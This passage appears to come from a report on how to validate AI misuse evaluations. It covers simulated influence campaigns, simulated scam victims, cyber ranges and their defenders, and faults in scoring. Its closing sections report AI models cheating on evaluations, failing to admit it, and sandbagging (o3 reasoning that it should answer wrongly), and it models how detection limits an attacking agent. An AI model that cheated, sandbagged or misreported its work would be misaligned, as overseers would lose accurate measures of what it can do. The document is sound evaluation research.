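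The runs contain a milder example. Opinions on Russia and on eating insects moved by almost the same amount, but the share of measured exposures that changed an opinion was 33.5% for Russia and 29.3% for insects. Russia also appeared in about 2.9% of civilians' measured posts, and insects in about 1.0%. A researcher with data from a real platform could count posts on a topic much more easily than changes of mind, so post frequency is the kind of second pattern that could help rule out wrong mechanisms.

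No output in *IO Factory* has been checked with such a comparison, and the paper states that its outputs do not estimate real-world persuasion. A further run with 100,000 civilians shows that the software can handle a large population, but not that the simulation is realistic. The system uses OASIS, an existing simulated platform. According to Larooij and Törnberg, an earlier test on OASIS found that simulated users followed other people's likes and dislikes more readily than humans do. If the models in *IO Factory* have the same tendency, they will exaggerate how far a campaign spreads through imitation, but a different model may not share it.

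*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* is more closely tied to real data. The researchers built the profiles of the 40 ordinary users from Twitter accounts active around the 2020 US election, and took their hypotheses from studies of real campaigns. They tested the ten campaigners under three conditions. In the first, the campaigners had only a common goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also discussed strategy every five steps. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 steps each.

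When campaigners knew who their teammates were, 96% of their re-shares were of one another's posts, up from 82%. With group discussion, the figure was 94%. The researchers conclude that knowing one's allies can produce almost as much coordination as planning together. The main text says that the campaigners received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix says that the prompt for the teammate condition adds "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being told to coordinate.

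The evidence on the audience is weaker. The share of original posts containing the campaign's hashtag rose from 42% with a common goal to 54% with group discussion, but the standard deviation across the three common-goal runs was 19 percentage points. Posts by campaigners also drew more re-shares from ordinary users, but the number of comments and the diversity of the audience hardly changed.

The platform's design would be hard to defend in a check of its concept. Each user received up to 100 recommended posts per step, half from accounts it followed and half at random from others. With only 50 accounts, a user could see much of what anyone had recently written, whereas a real campaign must compete for attention. Dense clusters and synchronised re-sharing also occur in real campaigns, so the simulation matches the direction of some known patterns. The researchers did not measure how closely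 it matches the size of those patterns, and they leave a comparison with verified campaigns to future work.

### A simulated forum compared with a real one

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, using an ordinary forum with no campaign on it. They simulated the technology section of Voat, a former discussion site similar to Reddit. They used ten 30-day samples of its data to set the simulation's population, growth and activity. They then ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the results with 30 samples of the same length from the real forum. They used a language model without the usual restraints so that hostile arguments could occur.

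| Average over 30 days | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Active users per day | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Threads started by the most active 1% (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Users in the network's central core | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Connections with repeated contact | 5.9% | 8.7% |

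The team counted the first three measures as matches because the 99% confidence intervals for the simulation and Voat overlapped. These matches are the least informative, since the researchers had used Voat data to set the population and activity levels. Overlap is also a lenient standard. The simulation had 14% more active users per day than Voat and still passed, because the real forum varied so much from month to month. Tomašević and colleagues acknowledge that their test could miss moderate differences. It would be better to decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable for the intended use, as Sargent's definition implies.

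The simulation produced 23% more comments than the real forum. Its threads were also longer, but this is largely the same failure, because average thread length depends almost entirely on the numbers of comments and threads. Of the simulated topics, 99.6% had a counterpart on Voat. This match was partly built into the simulation, because the simulated users shared links taken from Voat and were assigned technology interests.

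The failures in the lower half of the table are more informative about the mechanisms. On the real forum, a small group of people started a large share of the threads and formed a compact core connected to many others. Simulated users shared the activity much more evenly and returned less often to the same partners. Their opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones, but their comments were somewhat less toxic.

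The team suggests that the network was too diffuse partly because the simulated users had no memory of one another and a narrow range of activity. Both would distort a test of influence campaigns. Agents that try to win over a few prolific users would find hardly any to target, so the simulation would understate how well that strategy works. Because the users don't remember one another, it also could not test attempts to build trust over weeks. But real core members who know each other might notice a newcomer with an agenda, and their absence could make a campaign look easier than it is. The comparison shows which mechanisms need work, but it is still unknown whether these flaws would make a campaign's score too high or too low.

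Some of the mismatches look correctable. In a shorter experiment, giving the users neutral personalities reduced average toxicity by 47%. But if the team adjusts the personalities until toxicity matches, the match is no longer evidence that the simulation is accurate, and the adjusted version needs testing on data not used in the adjustment. The forum was also small and its discussions short. Tomašević and colleagues expect the same faults to grow in larger communities, where most real influence campaigns presumably take place.

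### Simulated victims

For fraud, the equivalent step would be to test the same agent on simulated and real victims and compare the results. Existing tests generally don't do this. In Squire's scam test, the human coders checked only the code and the scoring. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* is described by AISI as a scalable approach to measuring how text-based models can assist in three complex scenarios. It measures help to an offender, but not how victims would respond.

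The closest available comparison is the study of shopping tasks that Caban summarised. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-service agent that handles requests such as returning an order. A language model first played the customer, five times per task. From those results, the study selected 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each worked through four of these tasks with the same agent.

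The researchers summarised the disagreement as a calibration error:

error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with humans at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers at that level, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points. Comparing only the overall averages would have hidden most of this error, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with these participants and averaged 50% across the six simulated levels, a difference of less than five points.

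On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Part of this difference may be a statistical effect of how the tasks were sorted. The study apparently used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about 33% of the time (0.8^5). Such a task would look harder than it is, and the agent would probably do better on it with any new customer, human or simulated.

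The error on moderately difficult tasks is harder to attribute to chance in how the tasks were sorted by difficulty. The agent succeeded on these tasks in 60% of simulated runs but with only 39.0% of participants. Its success rate with the same simulated customer across all the retail tasks was 68%, so chance in the sorting would be expected to make the rate in a new trial higher than 60%. The exact size of the error is uncertain because there were only three tasks at each difficulty level.

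Conversations with simulated and human customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures, but only 24% of the human ones. People more often misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. Simulated customers were also more polite, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people. Instructing them to be less polite reduced some of the errors. Success rates alone would not have shown that the simulated customers followed their instructions more precisely than people did.

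The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulated victim may therefore represent one part of the population reasonably well and another badly. Fraudsters choose whom to contact, so an average over the whole population could be wrong for the people they target.

In these harmless tasks the customer and the agent wanted the same outcome, whereas in a scam their interests conflict. The study therefore does not show how large the error would be for fraud, or in which direction. Polite simulated buyers who follow the conversation's lead might be easier to deceive than people. But language models were trained on many warnings about scams, which might make them more suspicious than a tired person replying on a phone. The study does show that conversations can be similar in length and structure while the success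 rates differ.

Before testing anything on real people, evaluators could partly check simulated victims against scams that humans ran in the past. They could reconstruct the scams, send the original messages to the simulated victims, and compare the results with the records on patterns such as the share who pay at first contact, the share who pay after refusing once, the point where people drop out, and the differences between age groups. Matching only the first pattern would leave the same doubt as the two marketplaces that both gave 20%. If the simulated victims matched all four without adjustment, evaluators would have some reason to trust their responses to an AI agent using similar tactics, but much less if the agent found a tactic that no human fraudster had tried.

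## Checking a simulated network against real ones

A cyber range mostly simulates machines, which are easier to compare with their real counterparts than simulated forum users or scam victims are. An evaluator can count a firm's servers, read its update records and ask who watches its alarms without attacking anything. The evaluator can also change one feature of the range and run the same agent again.

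### Listing, counting and varying

To compare a range with real networks, the evaluator lists the features that could affect an attack, finds out how common each one is among the organisations the range represents, and then varies each feature in the range to see how much the score changes.

| Feature | What to record | Why it could change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Numbers of machines, accounts and separate zones | A large network has more weaknesses but takes longer to search |
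| Age | Share of old systems that nobody can update | Old systems keep known flaws |
| Cloud services | Whether an outside provider handles logins and data | The attacker needs different skills |
| Users | How many people work on the network and what they can open | People reuse passwords, but they may also notice something odd |
| Patching | Days between the release of a fix and its installation | Slow patching leaves known flaws open |
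| Monitoring | Which machines record activity and who reads the alerts | An intruder may have to work slowly or quietly |
| Response | Time from an alert to cutting off the intruder | An alert that nobody acts on stops nothing |
| Noise | Amount of ordinary traffic and number of false alarms | A busy network hides an intruder |
| Starting access | Outside, inside without a login, or inside with one | A later start skips part of the attack |

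The same agent can be a much greater threat to one population of firms than to another, depending on how many of them monitor their networks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts on unmonitored networks and 10% of attempts on monitored ones. If 70% of firms have no monitoring, the agent would succeed at 66% of firms (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). If only 30% have none, it would succeed at 34%.

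An evaluator could get these shares from surveys, from insurers' questionnaires or from companies that investigate breaches. All three have gaps. Insurers see only firms that apply for cover, and investigators see only firms that have found an intruder.

In the NCSC's 2026 annual review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, which summarises the review, adds that most successful attacks still rely on known vulnerabilities, weak credentials and deceiving people. To cover these attacks, an evaluator would need several starting positions, and simulated staff for the phishing. The 88% figure includes only incidents that came to light, so it may undercount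 routes that are harder to detect.

Varying the nine features one at a time takes ten versions of the range, including the original. At $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, ten runs of each version would cost about $17,000 in tokens. But changing one feature at a time can miss interactions. For example, adding only alerts or only responders might leave the score unchanged, although adding both would stop most attacks. Testing every combination of nine features with two settings each would take 512 versions (2^9). Ten runs of each would cost about $860,000 in tokens, plus the labour of building the versions. Statisticians usually test a balanced subset instead. A well-chosen 32 of the 512 versions can separate the effect of each feature from the effects of interactions between pairs.

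Comparing success rates can also miss differences in difficulty between networks, because a rate cannot rise above 100% on an easier network or fall below 0% on a harder one. The evaluator should therefore also record how far each run got, how long it took and how many alerts it caused.

### The Last Ones

AISI estimates that the 32 steps of The Last Ones would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished them in three of ten attempts and that a newer version did so in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. These rates are rough because each is based on only ten attempts.

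Step counts also measure how far an agent got in runs that stalled. AISI reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had never finished the range, completed 16.

Most of the known differences from a real network make The Last Ones easier. It is small, has no defenders or penalty for setting off alerts, and gives the attacker access at the start. AISI's designers arranged the weaknesses in sequence, so a route to the end always exists, whereas a real intruder can spend a week on a network that has no usable route.

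How much the simulation's lack of defenders matters depends on the firm. A 60% score probably greatly overstates the agent's chances against a company with competent security staff. At a small firm where nobody reads the alerts, the lack of defenders would make little difference, and one of the main remaining doubts would be that the simulation's attack route was planted.

In its April report on Mythos Preview, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models. It said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, partly fits that description.

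### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate systems, management and research. According to Help Net Security, the network's protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on individual machines. The agent starts on its own machine with a connection to the network but no login. To succeed, it must recover a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of that part of the network.

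Nobody planted a route to this goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC's design review did not find a complete route either. GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Mathur, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

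These results remove one doubt about The Last Ones, because the two Astra models could not have been following a path that a designer had planned. AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges. The gap between the old and new models is also unlikely to be specific to this network, since GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, which uses real software and hardware.

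AISI published a long list of caveats. Some probably make the score higher than it would be in an attack on a real organisation, and others probably make it lower, so the table sorts them by likely effect.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No security team or AI responder | Easier | Nobody cuts the agent off after an alert |
| Some Windows protections off | Easier | Stored login secrets are less secure |
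| Unintended head start | Easier | The agent can skip the outer machines |
| Model's safeguards off | Easier | The model does not refuse, as a public version might |
| Narrow goal | Easier | A real intruder must still steal data or cause damage |
| No legacy systems or clutter | Harder | The network has fewer forgotten weaknesses |
| No internet access | Harder | The agent cannot look anything up or download tools |
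| No human help | Harder | Nobody corrects the agent's mistakes |
| Small network | Either | There is less to search, but there are fewer ways in |
| No real users | Either | There is nobody to deceive and nobody to notice |
| Updates from before September 2026 | Either | Real firms may be further ahead or further behind |
| No cloud services | Either | Cloud systems have different defences and different flaws |

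The number of entries on each side means little, because one large effect can outweigh several small ones. Some entries also matter more for some predictions than for others. The head start from the misconfigured router, for example, rules out conclusions about breaking in from outside, but it matters much less for predictions about what happens once an attacker is inside.

The Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of a computer, were off because they did not work well in the nested virtual machines that AISI used to build the range. The sandbox therefore limited how realistic the network could be. AISI could measure the protections' effect by running a smaller version of the range on physical computers, once with them on and once with them off.

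The missing updates are harder to classify. Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, when the systems lacked at least two months of fixes. A firm that installs fixes within days would be harder to attack in this respect than the range, and one that updates twice a year could be easier. Without data on how quickly real firms install updates, an evaluator cannot say which kind of firm the range resembles more.

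AISI says that most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security, so "a fully on-premises network is unusual today". The models would not necessarily do worse against a typical firm, however. In separate work, AISI found that a leading model could discover a five-step attack on a cloud platform for less than £150 in tokens. The attack let an ordinary user reach other users' data, and AISI's engineers thought that a routine review would probably have missed it. One discovery is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it suggests that skill at chaining steps carries over to cloud systems.

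The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the range may be more secure than many live networks. Help Net Security also quotes him as saying that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. This is a rough, informal version of the counting step, from an organisation that deals with many real breaches. But it would be true whether the share was 1% or 40%, so nobody could test it as a forecast.

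The scores on the two ranges also cannot show how much a network's security matters. The more secure range had the higher score, 12 of 12 against 6 of 10, but the model was newer and the route, protections and goal were different. AISI plans to start agents both inside and outside the next version of Zero Energy, which would be a better test if the rest of the network stays the same. After that, adding a defender would be the most informative change.

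### What defenders do to the score

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes the most direct test of this change, in which AI defenders secured machines, watched for intruders and responded to them. The researchers report that the attacker's success rate was 41% to 100% without defenders and 0% to 55% with them.

The two ranges of figures cover different sets of networks. Of the 12 networks that the agent attacked without opposition, eight never had a defender. The table covers the other four, all attacked by Claude Opus 4.6. Two, with 6 and 30 machines, run on an open-source platform. The other two, a technology company and a pair of linked organisations, are commercial exercises. On the open-source networks, the partial defence was a single defending agent on one machine. On the commercial networks, the weaker defence was an agent running on a small model, alias2-mini, and the stronger was an agent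 running on Opus 4.6.

| Network | No defender | Partial or weaker defence | Strongest defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags |
| Technology company | 6 and 11 of 13 machines, in two sessions | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 machines |
| Two linked organisations | 3 to 16 machines, in four sessions | 0 of 15 machines | 0 of 15 machines |

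The reported 0% to 55% omits the middle column, where the attacker often did as well as before. The 55% appears to come from the technology company, where the attacker took six machines, compared with 11 when it was unopposed. Even in the six-machine run, it gained control of the whole domain, the system that manages the company's logins.

The fall from 11 machines to six is, by itself, weak evidence that the defender helped. In an earlier session without a defender, the attacker also took over only six, partly because some workstations crashed. The defender may well have slowed the attack, which lasted about 12 hours instead of four, but one defended run is not enough to distinguish the defender's effect from chance.

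The result for the two linked organisations needs a similar correction. Taking them over had required about 48 hours across several sessions, but the researchers stopped the defended runs after less than seven. An undefended session of about four hours had yielded three machines, so the fairer comparison is three machines without a defender and none with one. The small model defending the network also put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the target firewalls, and it watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker still took over no machines, which the researchers attribute mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place.

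On the two open-source networks, the defence gave complete protection when it covered every machine. On the 30-machine network, it did so by making every server unreachable. A real company that did this would shut down its own business. The test had no customers or staff, so it did not penalise the defender for halting all work, just as The Last Ones does not penalise an attacker for making noise. The test sessions also lasted only an hour, so a more patient attacker might have outlasted the defence.

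On the two commercial networks, the defenders also had the advantages of full documentation, administrator passwords for every machine and a 30-minute head start. Real security staff know their own network and have far longer than 30 minutes to prepare it, but they have other work to do and must distinguish an intruder's activity from that of employees.

All nine authors work for one of two companies with an interest in the outcome. Alias Robotics makes the small model, alias2-mini, and CYBER RANGES sells cyber exercises and supplied the two commercial networks. The paper presents alias2-mini as a competent defender and argues for ranges with active defenders, so its conclusions favour both companies' products. The commercial networks are not public, so outsiders can repeat only the work on the open-source ones. However, the researchers report the small model's failures in detail. At the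 technology company, it detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while the larger model took about two hours, but it then locked itself out of its own machine and lost 11 machines.

That failure shows why evaluators should measure detection and response separately. Together, the experiments give good reason to think that a defender covering an entire network can stop an agent of this strength, at least for a short time, but they do not provide a percentage by which to reduce other scores.

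*AgentCyberRange* provides evidence on how visible the attackers are. Its eight ranges have 156 internal machines, of which 43 lie on an attack path. The other 113 are decoys with no useful weakness, which make the networks more like real ones. Some ranges also have antivirus software, a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity, or honeypots (machines that exist only to reveal intruders).

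The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading through these networks. Agents wasted many steps on machines with no weakness. They repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, although they could also alter a program after antivirus software had removed it. These results show that an agent can make progress while leaving plenty of evidence for a defender to find. However, the researchers do not report results for the same range with and without its defences, so the benchmark does not measure how many successes a defender would have prevented.

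When the researchers told GPT-5.5 the specific weaknesses at the start, its score rose to 46.3%. A map of the network with less specific hints gave several agents little benefit. The basic score could therefore considerably underestimate what an attacker with inside knowledge can do, but only if that knowledge is precise.

An evaluator should not assume that newer models are harder to detect. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's tests of evading detection, despite being much better at exploiting flaws.

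### From a chance of detection to a success rate

A short calculation shows how much a defender could matter over a long attack. If an agent finishes an undefended range with probability p, the attack has n steps, and defenders have a chance d of stopping the agent at each step, then

P(success) = p × (1 − d)ⁿ

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32 steps of The Last Ones in 60% of its runs. If each step carried an independent 2% chance that defenders would stop the agent, it would finish in about 31% of runs (0.6 × 0.98^32). With a 10% chance per step, it would finish in about 2% (0.6 × 0.9^32). A difference that would be hard to notice at any single step can therefore determine whether the agent is a serious threat or rarely succeeds.

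These figures apply once the attacker is inside the network. If only one in five attempts to get in succeeded, the 31% would fall to about 6%.

The formula assumes that the chance of stopping the agent is the same at every firm and every step, and that the steps are independent. Real firms differ greatly. Suppose 80% of firms have nobody watching, and the other 20% have a team that stops the agent at half of all steps. The average chance of stopping the agent at each step is still 10%, but the agent succeeds in about 48% of attacks (0.8 × 0.6), because it succeeds 60% of the time at the unwatched firms and almost never at the others.

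Differences between steps, by contrast, lower the success rate. Suppose all firms are alike, but defenders never stop the agent at 28 of the steps and have an 80% chance of stopping it at each of the other four. The average over the 32 steps is again 10%, but the success rate is about 0.1% (0.6 × 0.2^4). An evaluator who knows only the average therefore cannot tell whether the success rate is 48%, 2% or 0.1%.

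Steps also affect one another. After a first alert, a security team may look harder and catch the next step more easily. An agent that loses access to one machine may become more careful, or it may try everything at once and become easier to detect. According to Diario TI, Haigh says that such attacks would be detectable but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. So the d in the formula is the chance that defenders notice a step multiplied by the chance that they then act quickly and correctly.

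Some defences are better modelled per hour than per step. Suppose defenders on Zero Energy had a 5% chance of stopping the agent in each hour, and every run took the model's median time. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 15.4 hours, would then succeed in about 45% of runs (0.95^15.4), and GPT-6 Astra, at 42.6 hours, in about 11% (0.95^42.6). The estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra would be too high if it worked faster by producing more detectable activity per hour.

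Evaluators can replace these invented probabilities with measurements with modest effort. They could mix their existing logs of undefended runs with records of ordinary work, then play them back to monitoring software or a security team. The results would show which steps raise an alert, how often someone notices it and how long the agent has left before anyone could act. Evaluators would still need some runs against a live defender, because a recording cannot show how an agent would react to losing a machine.

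## Checking that the score measures the agent's ability

Every estimate of what defenders would prevent starts from the agent's success rate in a range without defenders. If a fault in the test had caused two of the newer Mythos Preview's six successes on The Last Ones, its estimated success rate with a 2% chance of being stopped at each step would be about 21% (0.4 × 0.98^32) instead of 31%, and using a more realistic network would not have revealed the error.

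A score can predict results outside the sandbox only if both depend on the agent's ability. A leaked answer raises the score and a missing program lowers it, but neither problem would exist at a real target. Such faults also distort comparisons between agents, because models differ in how often they refuse, cheat or remember an answer. According to measurement theory, if a fraction r of the variance in scores reflects real differences in ability and the rest is unrelated to the real outcome, the correlation between score and outcome cannot exceed √r. If r is 0.5, the correlation can be at most about 0.71, however good the outcome data are.

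### Refusals, tools and prompts

Refusals lower the score because the harness usually records them as failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* distinguishes hard refusals, where the model says no, from soft refusals, where it stops working on the task without explanation. A search for phrases such as "I can't help" will miss soft refusals, so someone has to read the transcripts, which record what the agent wrote, ran and received. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic check of 6,390 transcripts that found both refusals and faults in tool use.

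How to correct a score for refusals depends on the claim it is meant to support. Suppose an agent refuses in three runs out of ten and succeeds in five of the other seven. For an ordinary user of the released model, the success rate is 50%. For someone who can get around the refusals, it lies between 50% and 80%, because the three refused runs might all have failed or all have succeeded. Excluding the refused runs gives 71%, but this estimate is valid only if the agent did not refuse harder tasks more often. Repeating the runs on a model that doesn't refuse gives a better estimate. AISI can disable developers' cyber filters to do this, though a model may still refuse because of its training.

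Weak tools and prompts also lower the score. *Log analysis* reports that tool errors account for half or more of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. In one cyber test, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Repeated error messages in the transcripts are the clearest sign of such a fault. Evaluators can also check for faults by asking a human expert to attempt the task with the agent's tools, or by running the agent with a second scaffold. When several national institutes tested agents together, AISI noted from earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Evaluators should improve the tools and prompts on separate practice tasks, not on the scored ones. Otherwise they may fit the prompts to the test and inflate the score.

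### Compute budgets

An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task even if it could have finished with more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that leading models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual limits. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That works out to about 5.4 points per doubling.

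Small token budgets lower scores most on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. No model completed The Last Ones, which takes a human 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million moved the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the past year's trend in time horizons about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. For example, a time horizon that doubled every eight months at the smaller budget would double every five at the larger one.

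Evaluators can detect the problem by plotting the score against the tokens used. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, suggests in a July note on metrics that a raw score is adequate if the curve is nearly flat, but that the metric must take spending into account if the curve is still rising. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that all ten models tested on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. A flat curve can have more than one cause. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off, probably because the oldest could get no further and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

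Giving an agent feedback or extra attempts can have the opposite effect. In that paper's cyber tests, the agent was told whether it had solved the task, and agents in the other tests could submit up to 999 answers. On a set of expert-level academic questions, repeated answers raised the score by 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each one was right and by 9.3 when it wasn't. The cyber tests had no version without this feedback, so we can't tell from them how much it helped. A real intruder usually learns at once whether a password works, but gets no confirmation from the firm that a stolen file is the valuable one.

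A larger budget per run isn't always closer to what an attacker would spend. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose runs that cost $2, $10 and $50 succeed 1%, 20% and 40% of the time. The cost per success is then $200, $50 and $125. A criminal who can try again would choose the $10 runs, but a state that wants one particular target might pay for the $50 runs. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which most serious attackers could afford.

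### Known answers, broken tasks and faulty scoring

If a model's training data contained the solution to a task, the score is too high. A run that produces the flag after very little work is a warning sign. Evaluators can compare results on old public tasks with results on new private ones of similar difficulty, or change the details of an old task so that the remembered answer no longer works. OpenAI's set of 20 recent browser flaws served a similar purpose. Unlike the flag from an old competition, however, knowledge of a published flaw in widely used software would also help a real intruder, so remembering it is not a fault.

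Broken tasks can raise or lower a score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* includes a case study of τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks using transcripts from 13 agents. In nine tasks, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. The agents' average rate of succeeding on all five attempts at a task was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks.

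These averages imply a pass rate of only about 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks, as expected if almost no agent could pass them. But the search was designed to find tasks that understated agents' capability. It began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and its automated graders had instructions to disregard successful runs, so it could not have found tasks that were too easy to pass. A study that Caban cites found that fault in a set of airline booking tasks, where an agent that did nothing passed 38%. It also found flawed tasks in seven of the ten agent benchmarks it examined.

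Scoring errors can occur even when the task is sound. *Log analysis* cites a scoring bug that understated one model's performance by 16% on a set of software tasks, and overly strict numerical limits that understated another's by 17% on a test of reproducing scientific results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an error in the other direction in R-Judge, a test of whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records it catches):

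F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, although the program cannot tell safe records from unsafe ones.

Two easy checks catch many of these faults. An agent that does nothing, or always gives the same answer, should score close to zero, and a correct solution written by a person should pass every time. Where a language model does the grading, people should grade a sample as well. The percentage of grades that match is a poor measure of the model's grading, because if 90% of runs fail, a grader that always answers "fail" agrees with people 90% of the time without detecting any successes. Statistics that correct for chance agreement avoid this problem, but Caban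 found that 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation reported none.

### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. AISI used a language model to check transcripts from its cyber tests, and all five models it examined had tried to cheat in some runs, without any prompt to do so. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates were:

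| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. If it missed one attempt in five and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 17.6% rather than 14.1%. AISI had revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but any that remained would make the true rate lower. The rates also count all attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised its published scores.

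Asking models whether they cheated is a poor way to detect cheating, because they did not consistently admit to it. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The rates showed no clear trend with capability, and AISI suspects that training methods matter more.

When an agent succeeds by breaking a test's rules, evaluators have to ask whether it would also succeed in a different environment, because the test is supposed to predict performance elsewhere. *Log analysis* gives this reply to the reasonable objection that an attacker would not care about the rules, and that an agent that breaks into a machine outside the task's scope has still broken into a machine. For hacking, the answer depends on the shortcut. Looking up an answer that someone wrote for the test is almost no evidence that the agent could attack real targets.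 Attacking the test equipment may show real skill, but in a different task and against a different kind of target. Evaluators should record such an attack separately, because counting it as a plain success or a plain failure loses that information.

The choice can greatly change the result. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

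| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks, which were the most informative about the horizon. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. The direct remedy is to close the shortcut and rerun the affected tasks, although a capable model may find another.

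### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. If it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, its capability score is too low. *Log analysis* quotes a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a good result would bring a penalty. Recognising a test can also raise the score, because an agent that knows it is solving a puzzle can infer that a solution exists and may keep searching where a real intruder would give up.

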